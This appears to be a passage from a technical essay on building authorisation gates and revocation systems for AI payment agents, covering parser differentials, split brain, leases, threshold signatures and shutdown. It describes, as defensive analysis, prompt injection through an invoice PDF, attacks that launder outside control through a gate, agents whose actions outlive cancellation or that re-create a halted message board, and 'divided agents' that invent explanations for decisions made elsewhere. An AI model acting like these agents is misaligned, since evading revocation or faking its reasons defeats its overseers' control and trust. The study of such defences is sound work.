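5. It commits to the new order, adds the nonce and counter, and signs.
6. The software in front of the bank's payment system verifies the signature, nonce and counter, and releases the transfer only if they are all correct.

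Most of this comes from McFadzean's recomposition. The gate treats outside input as untrusted data, parses and rebuilds the order internally, binds its authorisation to the rebuilt version, and refuses to forward, wrap or sign anything it hasn't interpreted. I added the rules in step 4 because P2′ requires the gate to authorise an order but doesn't specify any criteria. A gate with no rules would satisfy P2′ and pay any account that the supplier's agent named.

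Rebuilding doesn't necessarily change the order, either. If the supplier's agent already used the gate's format, the new order will match the old one byte for byte. But rebuilding does ensure that the gate has parsed every part of an order before the order reaches the bank.

### Why checking the original isn't enough

If the gate checked the received order and passed it on, which would be simpler than rebuilding it, the bank might read the same text differently. Suppose the order is in JSON, a common text format for data, and gives the amount twice, first as 120 and then as 12,000. The JSON standard doesn't settle which value counts. If the gate's parser keeps the first and the bank's keeps the last, the gate approves €120 and the bank pays €12,000. Security engineers call such a disagreement a parser differential. Rebuilding the order removes this one, because the gate's version contains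 a single amount. The bank could still misread the gate's format, for example by taking "1.200" as one euro and twenty cents when it stands for twelve hundred euros.

A signature covers bytes, so the gate also needs a canonical form, meaning one fixed way to write each order. Imagine a careless format that puts the supplier number and the amount next to each other with nothing in between. An order to pay supplier 412 €5,000 becomes "4125000", and so does an order to pay supplier 41 €25,000. A signature on one is valid for the other. If $s$ writes an order as bytes and $p$ parses bytes into an order, the gate can avoid this by ensuring that

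$$p(s(o))=o\quad\text{for every order } o$$

Two different orders then can't share the same bytes, since $p$ would have to turn those bytes back into both. The gate should also sign only $s(p(x))$ for any received text $x$. If two messages contain the same order in different layouts, their signed versions are then identical apart from the anchor, which helps the company notice that it is about to pay an invoice twice. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) sets rules of this kind for the order of field names and the format of numbers.

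Canonical bytes don't help when two different requests have the same effect. For example, an agent that can't change the payee on an order might change the account number in the supplier record just before the transfer. *On Kernel Boundaries* (Morningstar, 2025) describes a check for "capability equivalence", in which the gate compares proposals by what they would make possible. The gate rejects any proposal that would set the variable `gate_enabled` to false, whatever the proposal is called. The check is mechanical, but it covers only effects that somebody listed in advance.

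The private copy in step 1 protects the order against changes between check and use. Without it, the invoice reader could replace an account number after the gate had checked it but before the gate signed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attack. The copy doesn't protect against changes outside the order, though. After the gate has signed, someone may cancel the purchase or discover that the supplier's account is fraudulent. The IETF Internet-Draft *AgentEnvelope Authority and Legitimacy* (2026) describes such a command as still signed and verifiable but no longer legitimate. The company can reduce the risk by making signatures expire quickly and checking the supplier record again just before the transfer.

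Encryption would defeat the procedure. The gate could sign an encrypted order and later prove which bytes it had signed, though only the supplier's agent could identify the payee. P2′ therefore forbids signing any payload whose meaning the gate can't determine.

That rule is easy to apply to payments, because a payment has a few fields with fixed meanings. It is much harder to apply to code deployment, because a gate can parse a thousand-line program and reproduce it exactly without establishing what it will do when it runs. Recomposition is most useful where a short, structured order fully determines the effect.

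### The attacks and the claimed result

McFadzean's list of attacks includes attempts to exploit a partitioned gate as well as the following:

| Attack class | What it might look like at the payments company | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy laundering | The supplier's agent provides the policy that picks which invoices to pay | Rebuilds each order, though the policy still picks them |
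| Compressed delegation | The payments agent expands a short code from outside into a list of transfers | Rebuilds each transfer, though the list still comes from outside |
| Pre-commitment forwarding | An order arrives with someone else's approval attached | Ignores that approval and requires its own |
| Authority token smuggling | An unreadable token would make the bank release money | Refuses to pass the token on |
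| Replay and fabrication | Someone resubmits yesterday's order or invents a history for a new one | Checks the anchor and the earlier commitment |
| Parser differentials | An order gives two amounts | Rejects it, or sends its own version with one amount |
| Hash ambiguity | Two orders have the same bytes, or one order has several possible versions | Signs only the canonical form |
| TOCTOU mutation | The account number changes after the check | Works from a private copy |

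An attack counted as successful if an outside authority caused execution without detection. Morningstar reports that the gate rejected every delegation attempt before execution, and that attempts succeeded under the same conditions against baseline systems without P2′.

The entries for policy laundering and compressed delegation make "every attempt" hard to interpret. Readable, well-formed orders from an outside policy are only advice, which P2′ allows, so the gate can reject them only if they break one of its other rules. Presumably the tests counted attempts to get an outside product executed without recomposition, which are much easier to stop than outside control.

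Morningstar's notes also don't give the number of trials. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% after 30 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. This assumes that the attacks are a fair sample of what a real attacker would try, and the person who designed a defence is unlikely to choose such a sample. Repeating the same attack on a deterministic program provides no new evidence.

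Morningstar's account of the related kernel-integrity prototype gives more detail about the set-up but likewise no counts. In a small deterministic environment, an honest agent respected the gate's boundaries while a "pseudo agent" tried to get round them by calling the actuator directly, laundering forbidden acts through delegation, reusing old anchors and relabelling forbidden acts. The prototype blocked every attempt. A convincing follow-up would publish the gate's code, let outsiders choose the attacks, and connect the gate to an actuator that wasn't built for the experiment.

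### Is this just a reference monitor?

P2′ follows from a few premises in a few lines. For the payments company, the premises are:

1. The bank releases money only for orders with a valid signature from the gate.
2. Only the gate can use the signing key.
3. The gate is intact, and signs only orders that it has parsed correctly, rebuilt and authorised.
4. The bank reads every signed order as the gate does.

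Suppose the bank makes a transfer. By premise 1, the order had a valid signature, and by premise 2, the gate made that signature. By premise 3, the gate rebuilt and authorised the order, and by premise 4, the bank carried out that order and not a different reading of it. The gate therefore authorised every transfer the bank makes. The argument does not depend on the attacker's intelligence or the downsides of refusing.

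Much of this restates the reference monitor. Premise 1 is Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, and premise 3 combines his requirements that it be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. P2′ usefully adds that McFadzean's gate must also produce the order that the actuator carries out, whereas Anderson's monitor compared a request with a list of permitted accesses. This blocks parser differentials, late changes and sealed instructions, which a monitor that only checks permissions could miss.

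McFadzean has accepted a similar charge about another of his results, the Reflective Stability Theorem. It states that if an agent can evaluate only changes to itself that preserve its kernel, it will never choose a change that destroys the kernel. A post on Morningstar (2025)'s site says that readers who call this a tautology are right but have missed the point. According to the post, the difficulty lies in the definitions and their enforcement, as with the programming-language result that well-typed programs don't go wrong.

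The corresponding reply for the gate is that drawing a boundary is different from showing that it holds against an adversary. This is fair, but the premises then have to be proved. At a real company, for example, the bank may also accept instructions by telephone, and tests on a system with one purpose-built actuator can't rule that out. McFadzean also doesn't claim to have shown that the gate's internal logic is safe from corruption.

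### What should the gate compare an order with?

P2′ leaves the criteria open, so a company needs another way to decide which orders to approve. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which bases the decision on where each part of an act came from. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. Another model extracts information from untrusted documents but can't call any tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

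Suppose the finance manager asks CaMeL to pay invoice 8841. A hidden instruction in the invoice PDF can't add a second transfer, because the model that writes the program never reads the PDF. But the instruction may still cause the model that reads it to extract the wrong account number. As with AgentCap, a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier records would stop that transfer. A gate that satisfied P2′ but had no such rule would parse the fraudster's account number and sign a new order containing it.

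Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop is modest, but the guarantee depends on policies that someone has to write and on a trustworthy initial request. A payments agent that responds to invoices all day has only a standing instruction to work from. Almost everything specific to a payment comes from outsiders, so the agent's security depends mostly on the policies.

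Several Internet-Drafts submitted to the IETF likewise place the decision at the moment of action. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026) covers MCP tool calls, code execution and financial settlement, among other things, and distinguishes a list of permitted connections from a final decision on each act. In *Hardware-Rooted National Control to Prevent Covert Intelligence Data Export*, Das, who gives his affiliation as "Independent Inventor", proposes enforcing such decisions in hardware. These drafts are individual submissions, not standards. They are valid for at most six months, and publication is not evidence that a mechanism works.

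### Can pressure tempt a gate that has no goals?

McFadzean tested P2′ under five kinds of pressure. An outside optimiser outperformed the gate, late authorisation counted as failure, proposals arrived at the worst possible moments, previously successful strategies suddenly stopped working, and refusal carried a severe penalty. These conditions give a system that optimises for results good reasons to let the outside optimiser take over.

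But a gate can refuse without weighing the consequences. The system McFadzean used to test P5 had no learning, planning or values. Code that rejects any order without a valid signature will do so even if the refusal bankrupts the company. If the P2′ gate is built the same way, its continued refusal under catastrophic penalties follows almost directly from its design and is little evidence of its strength.

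Pressure can still lead people to weaken or bypass the gate. A programmer who worries about delays may let orders through when a check times out, and an attacker can then cause a timeout on purpose. A finance manager whose suppliers are threatening to stop deliveries can raise the limit or pay through the bank's website.

A later experiment put similar pressure on an agent that makes choices. Morningstar (2026), in *VIII.5 — Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure*, summarises the paper, which lists McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 as its authors. The agent could act only if its justification for an action passed a fixed, mechanical check. The experimenters then exposed it to pressures that it could observe but wasn't allowed to use as reasons:

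| Pressure | Steps with a genuine choice | Steps that ended in gridlock or a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for approaching a violation or for delay | About 100% | About 0% |
| Commands from a claimed authority | About 30–40% | About 60–70% |
| Delays, retries and rejections | About 60% | About 30–40% |
| An adversary that adapted to the agent | About 57% | Elevated, with no figure given |

McFadzean concludes that pressure made the agent less available without redirecting its choices. In *Failure Modes of Pressure* (2026), Morningstar puts the loss of throughput at more than 50%.

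The evidence for the part about choices is uneven. Rewards caused measurable drift in a control agent but not in the protected one, which supports the design. When commands came from a claimed authority, neither agent obeyed in any step that passed the check, so that test can't show that the design made a difference. The original measure for delays and rejections was confounded because heavy friction often stopped the agents from choosing. After a correction, neither agent showed the predicted drift.

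An early run with the adaptive adversary was invalid under the framework's own rules, partly because the agent had too few genuine choices. The final run had 280 such choices and an error rate of 0.7%, or about two errors.

VIII.5 didn't test the P2′ gate, but its finding about availability probably applies there too. An attacker who can't get an order approved may still be able to stop other orders from going through. Morningstar also points out that pressure starts to influence the agent once designers let it treat speed or reward as a reason. The payments company would make this mistake if it let urgent invoices skip the purchase-order check, since any fraudster can mark an invoice as urgent.

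### Waiting, refusing and paying anyway

Suppose 100 legitimate orders reach the gate each day, and each refusal costs €40 in staff time and late fees. Suppose also that the gate's checks take two minutes on average, with times that follow an exponential distribution. If the gate refuses every order whose checks are unfinished after $t$ minutes, it refuses a share $e^{-t/2}$ of the orders.

| Cut-off | Legitimate orders refused per day | Daily cost of refusals |
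|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 37 | €1,470 |
| 6 minutes | 5 | €200 |
| 10 minutes | 0.7 | €27 |

Most invoices are due in weeks, so the company can easily wait ten minutes. A trading system or a machine controller might have less than a second, and would need faster checks or many of its actions would be refused.

When time runs out, the gate can either refuse the order or let it through. Let $q$ be the probability that an unfinished order is fraudulent, $L$ the loss from paying a fraudulent order, and $c$ the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is cheaper if

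$$qL>(1-q)c,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\frac{c}{L+c}$$

With a possible loss of €12,000 and a refusal cost of €40, the threshold is 0.33%, or about one order in 300. The company should refuse even if fraud is normally rarer than that. An attacker who can slow the checks down also influences which orders remain unfinished, so the average rate of fraud is the wrong value for $q$.

The same is true if the gate breaks down for a day. Refusing all 100 orders costs €4,000, while an attacker who finds the gate open could take the full daily limit of €50,000. Closing the gate is cheaper if the chance of such an attack that day is above 8%. Below that, paying is cheaper, but the company could usually do better by postponing the payments until the next day.

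For some actuators, letting the order through has the lower expected cost. Suppose wrongly refusing to open a pressure-relief valve would cost €10 million and opening it unnecessarily would cost €100,000. Refusal is then cheaper only if the order is at least 99% likely to be an attack. McFadzean counts refusal as a success even when the consequences are catastrophic, but for this valve it would usually be a dangerous malfunction. The designer could instead give the gate a fixed rule to open the valve whenever the pressure is too high, without waiting for an agent's order.

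In *VII.8 — Architectural Survivability Under Adversarial Pressure* (2026), Morningstar reports McFadzean's own conclusion that structural rules can preserve a system's ability to recover but can't guarantee high availability. A company that can't tolerate outages will want a backup gate, and then two components will be able to authorise payments.

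## What happens when the authorising component is split, copied or cut off?

Suppose the company's main gate is in Dublin and it installs a backup in Frankfurt. Each gate has the signing key and its own record of the day's total. The backup takes over if it receives no message from Dublin for 30 seconds. Then the link between the gates fails, but both can still reach the bank.

1. At 9:00 the link fails. Both records show €0 spent.
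2. Thirty seconds later, Frankfurt takes over. Dublin is still running.
3. By noon Dublin has released €50,000 and stops at the limit.
4. Frankfurt has released another €50,000 and stops too.

The bank has paid out €100,000 against a limit of €50,000, although both gates followed their rules and nobody stole a key. Engineers call it split brain when two components each exercise authority meant for one. Waiting longer before the takeover wouldn't solve the problem, because no messages arrive from a gate whether it has crashed or its link is broken.

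McFadzean's papers also use "split-brain" in a quite different sense. *Axionic Agency VI.1* applies it to an agent in which one process produces its behaviour and another produces its explanations. "Divided agent" is a clearer name for this, because it can happen inside a single machine without copies or broken links.

### Leases and slow clocks

A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent. In the payments company, a lease server could let one gate sign for 60 seconds at a time. If Dublin loses contact with the server, it stops signing when its lease runs out, and the server waits until then to give Frankfurt a lease.

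The gates and the server measure those 60 seconds on different clocks. Suppose each clock runs at between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ times the true rate. If Dublin's clock is slow, a lease of length $L$ really lasts up to $L/(1-\varepsilon)$. If the server's clock is fast, a wait of $W$ may really last only $W/(1+\varepsilon)$. To be safe, the server must wait for

$$W\ge L\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

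| Greatest clock error | Safe wait for a 60-second lease |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60.01 seconds |
| 1% | 61.2 seconds |
| 10% | 73.3 seconds |

Dublin should also time the lease from when it sent the request, because the reply takes time to arrive. With ordinary clocks the extra wait is trivial, but an attacker who can change Dublin's clock can break the assumption.

Perfect clocks wouldn't be enough either. Dublin might check its lease with one second left, but the operating system might then suspend the program for 20 seconds before it sends the order, or the order might sit in a network queue. Either way, the bank would receive a correctly signed order from a gate whose lease had ended.

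### Fencing tokens

The bank can catch these late orders if the lease server numbers the leases in increasing order. Each gate includes its lease number, called a fencing token, in every order it signs. The bank records the highest number it has received and rejects any order with a lower one. If Dublin had lease 33 and Frankfurt has lease 34, the bank rejects Dublin's late order once it has received an order with number 34.

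If Dublin's late order reaches the bank before Frankfurt has sent anything, the highest number the bank has seen is still 33, so it pays. Frankfurt could then start from its own record of €0 and spend the full limit again. To prevent this, Frankfurt should register number 34 with the bank before signing anything, wait for confirmation, and take the day's total from the bank. After the confirmation, the bank will reject any order from Dublin. The bank must also keep the number through a restart, and must check it and accept the payment in one indivisible step.

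With this procedure, a bad clock can interrupt payments but can't give two gates access to the bank at once. But the actuator has to take part, and a company usually can't redesign its bank's software. It could instead put a small program in front of the bank that checks the numbers and alone holds the bank credential, though that program would then need its own backup.

### Voting on who is in charge

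The lease server can fail as well, so designers often replace it with several voting machines. Suppose there are five, each votes for only one gate per lease number, and a gate needs three votes. Any two sets of three out of five share at least

$$3+3-5=1$$

machine. That machine voted only once, so Dublin and Frankfurt can't both have lease 34. A group large enough to decide is called a quorum. If a broken link leaves Dublin with two voters and Frankfurt with three, Dublin can't renew its lease and Frankfurt can take over. The system also keeps working if any two voters crash. Each voter must save its vote before sending it, or it might vote again after a restart.

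This assumes honest voters. If an attacker controls voter 3, Dublin can win with voters 1, 2 and 3 while Frankfurt wins with 3, 4 and 5. The two sets then need an honest machine in common. Suppose up to $f$ of the $n$ voters may lie. Those voters may also stay silent, so a gate can't count on more than $n-f$ votes. Two sets of that size share at least

$$2(n-f)-n=n-2f$$

machines. At least one of them is honest if $n-2f\ge f+1$, which gives $n\ge 3f+1$.

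For one liar, that means four voters and quorums of three. If voter 4 is the liar and voters 1, 2 and 4 choose Dublin, Frankfurt can get votes only from 3 and 4, which isn't enough. With three voters, a gate could wait for only two votes, and the liar could give each gate its second vote. Castro and Liskov's 1999 design, which made such systems fast enough for practical use, needs $3f+1$ machines for the same reason.

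The value of $f$ has to cover all the voters that could fail at once. Four voters with the same bug or the same administrator may all fail together. Four copies of one language model would be a particularly poor choice, because a single hidden instruction might change all their votes. Choosing the lease holder requires no judgement, so ordinary code can do it.

### Refuse, or risk two holders

Votes and leases keep Dublin from acting alone by making it stop. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), proved that no design can avoid this kind of choice between stopping and acting alone. In a network that may lose messages, a system can't guarantee both that every read returns the latest completed write and that every request to a working machine gets an answer.

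Their proof divides the machines into two groups and loses every message between them. One group completes a write. Someone then asks the other group for the value, and since nothing has reached that group, it can only answer with the old one. For the payments company, the value is the amount already spent. Suppose Frankfurt receives a request for €50,000 on two different mornings:

- On Monday, Dublin has paid nothing, so Frankfurt should pay.
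- On Tuesday, Dublin has already paid €50,000, so Frankfurt should refuse.

If Frankfurt is completely cut off from Dublin's activity, it receives the same messages on both mornings and must respond the same way. It either pays and breaks the limit on Tuesday, or refuses and blocks a legitimate payment on Monday. Gilbert and Lynch showed that this dilemma is unavoidable even if the machines have clocks that run at the same rate.

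The bank in the earlier example could settle the matter because both gates could reach it. The choice returns if Frankfurt pays through a different bank, or if the bank's own data centres lose contact with each other. Fencing tokens therefore move the problem to the actuator, which helps only if both gates use the same actuator and its parts stay in contact.

A company can partly avoid the choice by dividing the limit in advance. If each gate may spend €25,000, the total can't exceed €50,000 however long the link is down. A €30,000 invoice would have to wait, though, and neither gate could use what the other had left over. There would also be two holders, each with half the budget. Some powers can't be divided, such as choosing which version of a program goes live, so a gate that is cut off has to wait before using them.

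### Clones and restored backups

So far, the two gates have had different lease numbers. If an operator clones the Dublin machine while it is running, the original and the clone both have number 34 and the same keys and memory. The voters approved 34 before the clone existed, and the bank sees the same number from both machines. Since the clone contains everything the original does, only something outside the two machines can tell them apart.

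A backup can cause the same problem without two machines running together. Suppose the operator saves the gate's state at 9:00, when the total is €0. The gate then pays €50,000. In the afternoon the operator restores the 9:00 state, and the gate can sign for another €50,000. An enclave doesn't prevent this by itself. It can encrypt its stored state so that the operator can't read or change it, but the operator still has the file and can return an old version, which will decrypt normally.

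A monotonic counter, which only goes up, gives the enclave something to compare the file with. If the counter and the file both start at 17, an order goes through as follows:

1. The enclave raises the counter and gets back 18.
2. It saves a new file with the new total and the number 18.
3. It signs the order.

If the operator restores the earlier file, the enclave will not start, because the file holds 17 and the counter reads 18. The same counter can also reveal a second copy on the same machine. If both copies start at 17 and one signs an order, the other gets back 19 instead of 18 and must stop.

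However, a power failure between steps 1 and 2 also leaves the counter one ahead of the file. The enclave can't tell this from an attack, so it has to stop until a person intervenes. A counter in Dublin also doesn't constrain a gate in Frankfurt that has its own counter. In ROTE, a 2017 design by Matetic and colleagues, enclaves on several machines keep the count together. This removes the dependence on one machine but requires enough of the enclaves to be in contact.

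### Dividing the key

The company can also divide the signing key so that no single component has it. A threshold signature scheme gives each of $n$ components a share of the key. Any $t$ of them can sign together, but fewer cannot.

Take a key $k$ that any two of three components can use. The designer picks a random number $a$ and gives component $i$ the share $s_i=k+ai$, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. In the signature scheme of Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, the signature on an order $m$ is $H(m)^k$, where $H$ turns the order into an element of a mathematical group. Each component contributes $\sigma_i=H(m)^{s_i}$, and components 1 and 2 can combine their parts:

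$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2}=H(m)^{2(k+a)-(k+2a)}=H(m)^k$$

The bank receives an ordinary signature, and nobody has reassembled $k$. One share reveals nothing about $k$, because $a$ is random. If someone creates the shares from an existing key, they must delete the original. Alternatively, the components can generate their shares jointly, so that the full key never exists in one place.

This stops a single compromised component from paying alone, but the threshold also has to be high enough to prevent split brain:

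| Shares needed | Can two isolated groups both sign? | Can they if one component has been cloned? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | Yes, as two pairs | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | No | Yes, with a copy of the same component in each pair |
| 3 of 4 | No | No |

A cloned component acts like the lying voter, because it can support both sides. That is why three of four works again here.

The components also need a shared record of payments. Suppose signing an order takes three of four shares, and each component counts only the orders it signed. There are four possible groups of three. If each group signs one order for €16,000, the company pays €64,000, but each component has signed only three of the orders and counts €48,000.

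Threshold signatures also don't prevent collusion. Any $t$ components can together sign any message, including orders on behalf of an outsider, and the bank may have no way to tell which of them took part. With a threshold of three, three components must cooperate to relay a command, instead of one. That is a real improvement if different people run the three components with different software, but a much smaller one if all three use the same model to judge whether an invoice looks genuine.

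### McFadzean's partitioning tests

In two papers, McFadzean claims that attacks exploiting a divided gate failed. The adversary in *Axionic Agency VI.3* can separate or recombine the parts of a system. The tests of P5, the invariant about where an act came from, included attempts to bypass the gate by partitioning its components, and none succeeded. *Axionic Agency VI.4* lists "split-brain routing", which exploits a partition of the gate, among the attacks that failed in tests of P2′, the rule that the gate must rebuild and authorise each act.

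The companion post, *Authority Without Delegation* (2025), doesn't mention partitions among its test conditions. In the notes on the kernel-integrity prototype, Morningstar uses "split-brain resistance" for the prototype's success against an agent that produced convincing compliance records without earning permission to act, which is closer to the divided agent than to a broken link.

What the partition results mean depends on which parts lost contact:

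| What is separated | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| The part that commits to an order and the part that verifies it | The actuator gets no valid history and does nothing |
| The gate and its counter | The gate stops, or signs with an old value that the actuator should refuse |
| Two complete gates with one actuator | Both can pay, unless the actuator or a shared record enforces a single holder and total |
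| Two complete gates with two actuators | Both can pay, and neither actuator can detect it alone |

The separations in the first two rows are easy to handle because a missing signature or counter value stops the payment. The last two are much harder, and the nonces and counter from VI.3 wouldn't necessarily help, because two complete gates could each have a valid counter.

The double payment might not even count as a failure under P2′. In the Dublin and Frankfurt example, a genuine gate parsed, rebuilt and authorised every order. P2′ sets no limit on the number of gates, so the rule is satisfied even though €100,000 leaves the account. VI.3 also contains no claim that a gate keeps its identity over time, so it is unclear whether a restored copy counts as the same gate.

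To assess the claim, an outsider would need a diagram of the parts and the links that the attacker could cut. They would also need to know where the keys and counters were, how many actuators there were, and whether the attacker could change clocks or restore old states. The test should measure total spending against the limit, including after the parts reconnect. *From Power to Agency* (2026) summarises McFadzean's later roadmap, which begins with a foundation that can lease and revoke power under adversarial conditions. Anyone building one would have to make these choices explicit.

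### Work that outlives its agent

A permission can also remain in use after the principal has withdrawn it. Suppose the finance manager shuts down the payments agent after a fraud alert. The agent may already have started sub-agents, scheduled transfers for tomorrow, and arranged callbacks (requests that another service sends later, perhaps when a delivery arrives). Bucci calls this a governance version of the time-of-check problem, because the authority that someone checked when issuing a permission may be gone by the time the action happens. He proposes tracking whether the person behind a delegation can still redirect or revoke it at that moment.

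Common agent software offers weak protection. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks with small scripted workflows and no language model. All six had at least one case in which a tool took effect after a reported cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. Three frameworks also reported a timeout and then let the effect happen. The OpenAI Agents SDK instead refused to attach a timeout to a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer. The effects were entries in a log, so the tests show that these failures exist but not how often they occur in real deployments.

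Protocols between agents don't guarantee that a cancellation will work. The documentation for A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, says that an agent will attempt a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed", according to a survey in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026). Under MCP, the receiver may ignore a cancellation request. This is reasonable for work that can no longer be stopped, but the company can't treat an acknowledgement as proof that nothing more will happen.

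A harness may also mistake a stop for a failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes this error for a stop that arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a request. Since retries usually follow failures, the mistake could restart the work. The study's own harness failed one stop test once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

Clearing the queue of waiting actions won't necessarily help. In Zhan and colleagues' workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when a late alert arrived, and the rest would have come from later work. Their system traces which tasks have used the faulty data and blocks those tasks' actions. It also gives sub-agents leases, and a local program ends any task that outlasts its lease. Before each device command, a gateway checks the permission again while holding the same lock that a stop command needs, so every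 command falls either before or after the stop.

This blocked every faulty action after an alert in the main tests, which assumed that agents wouldn't adapt to evade the system. But in a stress test with 63 agents across 16 to 63 simulated sites, none of the 22 runs reached confirmed containment, and harmful actions continued after the alert in 21. The central coordinator was reading the sites' logs tens of seconds late. The system never falsely reported success.

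Stopping every agent may also fail to stop a power from spreading if the next agents get the same power. Zhan and colleagues recount the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face. The agents had used shared credentials for a package repository to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. A company that wants to stop a power from spreading has to withdraw the power as well as end the processes using it.

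### Proving that a revoked power is gone

DelegateGuard handles part of this by revoking every grant derived from the one the company withdraws. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) points out that this approach can miss a message already sent to another service, and can shut down a shared worker that also has permission from someone else.

They define a stricter goal called root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is an original grant, such as the finance manager's permission to the payments agent, and quiescence means that nothing can use that grant for a new protected act. At the payments company, the procedure would be roughly this:

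1. Cut. A central ledger permanently retires the grant, so that nobody can derive new permissions from it.
2. Trace. The system finds every task, token, queued order and callback that depends on the grant.
3. Fence. The bank and every other place where an act takes effect install a barrier against the retired grant.
4. Account. Each service lists the orders it accepted before its barrier, and the system matches every message sent between services with an arrival, a refusal or an expiry.
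5. Certify. A verifier issues a certificate only if all of this is complete and consistent.

Let $c$ be the cut, $b_p$ the barrier at place $p$, and $k$ any order that $p$ accepts under the old grant and that was outstanding at the cut or arrived after it. With $\prec$ meaning "comes before", a certificate requires

$$c\prec b_p\quad\text{and}\quad k\prec b_p$$

for every place and every such order. An order can therefore still succeed between the cut and the barrier, but it must appear in the accounts. A worker with a second, independent permission may continue the same operation after explicitly switching to that permission.

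The matching in step 4 is necessary because local reports can be accurate and still miss an order. The purchasing service may have nothing left to send, and the bank nothing waiting, while an order is in transit between them.

The adversary controls the agent's planning and all its cooperating descendants. It can schedule callbacks, race against cancellation, and delay, repeat or reorder messages. It can also crash the coordinator, and the network may stay partitioned indefinitely. The adversary can't forge signatures, alter the ledger, compromise the barriers, or act through a route missing from the company's list of services.

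Zhu and Wang prove that under nine assumptions the verifier never issues a false certificate. The most demanding assumption is that the list of places where the grant could have an effect is complete. The proof would not cover a payments agent that had opened an account with a service nobody knew about. To show that a certificate will arrive at all, they need two further assumptions, that services recover and that messages are eventually settled. If a service is unreachable or provides too little information, the verifier returns "Indeterminate", and no timeout or majority vote can change that result to a success. If it finds live work, it returns "Not-Quiescent".

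The test suite had 17 cases, all on a local system with no real providers and no real payments. Its most informative comparison used an effect that a worker process had already scheduled before anyone intervened:

| Intervention | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and cut, but no barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 0 of 2 |

The barrier also held after a restart and against a process with an outdated view of the ledger. All 17 cases had the expected result, and a separately written checker rejected 44 of 44 altered records. These results mainly confirm that the software follows its specification, but the comparison also shows that the barrier at the point of action made the difference.

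### Revoking a power from a holder out of reach

A rule against false certificates doesn't guarantee that payments stop. If the company's ledger can't reach the bank, the bank can't install the barrier, and a payments agent that can still reach the bank may keep paying with its old token. The verifier would correctly return "Indeterminate" while those payments continued. A Decentralized Identity Foundation paper makes the same exception in its requirements for sharing, under which delegated permissions must be revocable "modulo network partitions".

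Only a permission that ends without a message, such as a lease, can close this gap. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the system has an authenticated time source and known limits on clock error and delay. The bank should check the expiry itself, since a payments agent can choose to ignore its own clock.

A ten-minute lease on the full €50,000 would still be a poor safeguard, because the agent could spend it all in the first minute. The company could instead issue ten-minute leases of €5,000 each, with the bank enforcing both limits and allowing only one live lease at a time. An agent that lost contact with the company could then spend at most €5,000 more. But legitimate payments would also stop within ten minutes of an outage, and any invoice above €5,000 would need separate approval while the company and the bank were in contact.

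## Can anyone tell which component really made the decision?

A lease and a barrier at the bank can ensure that a payment came from the right holder while its permission was still valid, but they don't show who chose the payment. Suppose the payments agent pays a €12,000 invoice and records that it paid because the invoice matched the purchase order. But it had actually asked the supplier's agent, which said yes, and a second process wrote the reason afterwards, so the payments agent is a divided agent.

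The recorded reason may even be true, because the invoice may match the order, but that isn't why the company paid. The next time the supplier's agent approves an invoice that doesn't match, the company will pay that one too and get an equally tidy explanation. Language models make the problem worse because they can easily produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

### Commit, anchor, reveal, verify

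McFadzean proposes a test called Anchored Causal Verification, the general form of the four steps behind P5. In Morningstar's notes on the paper, *Axionic Agency VI.2*, a prover such as the payments agent has to convince a verifier that can't look inside it. The prover first commits to either a log of its work or the rule it will apply. The verifier then sends the anchor, an unpredictable number, and the prover must show that its output took that number into account. The verification code doesn't need to interpret the output.

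A toy case shows how this can expose a divided agent. Let $x_1$ be the number of company records that match an invoice, and let $x_2$ be the number of warning signs, such as a new account number.

1. The agent commits to a rule. Paying gets the score $f_1$, holding the payment gets $4f_2$, and the higher score wins.
2. An invoice arrives with two agreeing records and one warning, so $x=(2,1)$. The verifier sends the random number 731.
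3. The agent multiplies both facts by it and reveals $f=(1462,\,731)$. The scores are 1,462 for paying and 2,924 for holding, so it holds the payment.
4. The verifier multiplies the facts in its own record by 731, compares the result with $f$, and checks that the committed rule leads to holding.

Multiplying both facts by the same positive number never changes which score is higher, so the random number has no effect on the decision.

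Suppose the supplier's agent secretly makes the decision and the payments agent pays. The payments agent's explaining process then needs factors that justify paying. If the verifier didn't know what the factors stood for and sent no random number, the explaining process could report $(3,0)$, which gives 3 for paying and 0 for holding. With the random number, the verifier accepts only $(1462,\,731)$, which means holding under the committed rule, so the explaining process can't report any pair that both passes the check and justifies the payment.

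### Three experiments in a grid world

*Axionic Agency VI.1* describes three experiments in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares with walls, hazards and objects, where nothing happens by chance. An honest agent used a single process to choose and explain its moves. A naive impostor used one planner to choose its moves and another to make up the explanations. A coherent impostor had the same division but also tried to keep its explanations consistent. A fixed program, the kernel, ran the checks.

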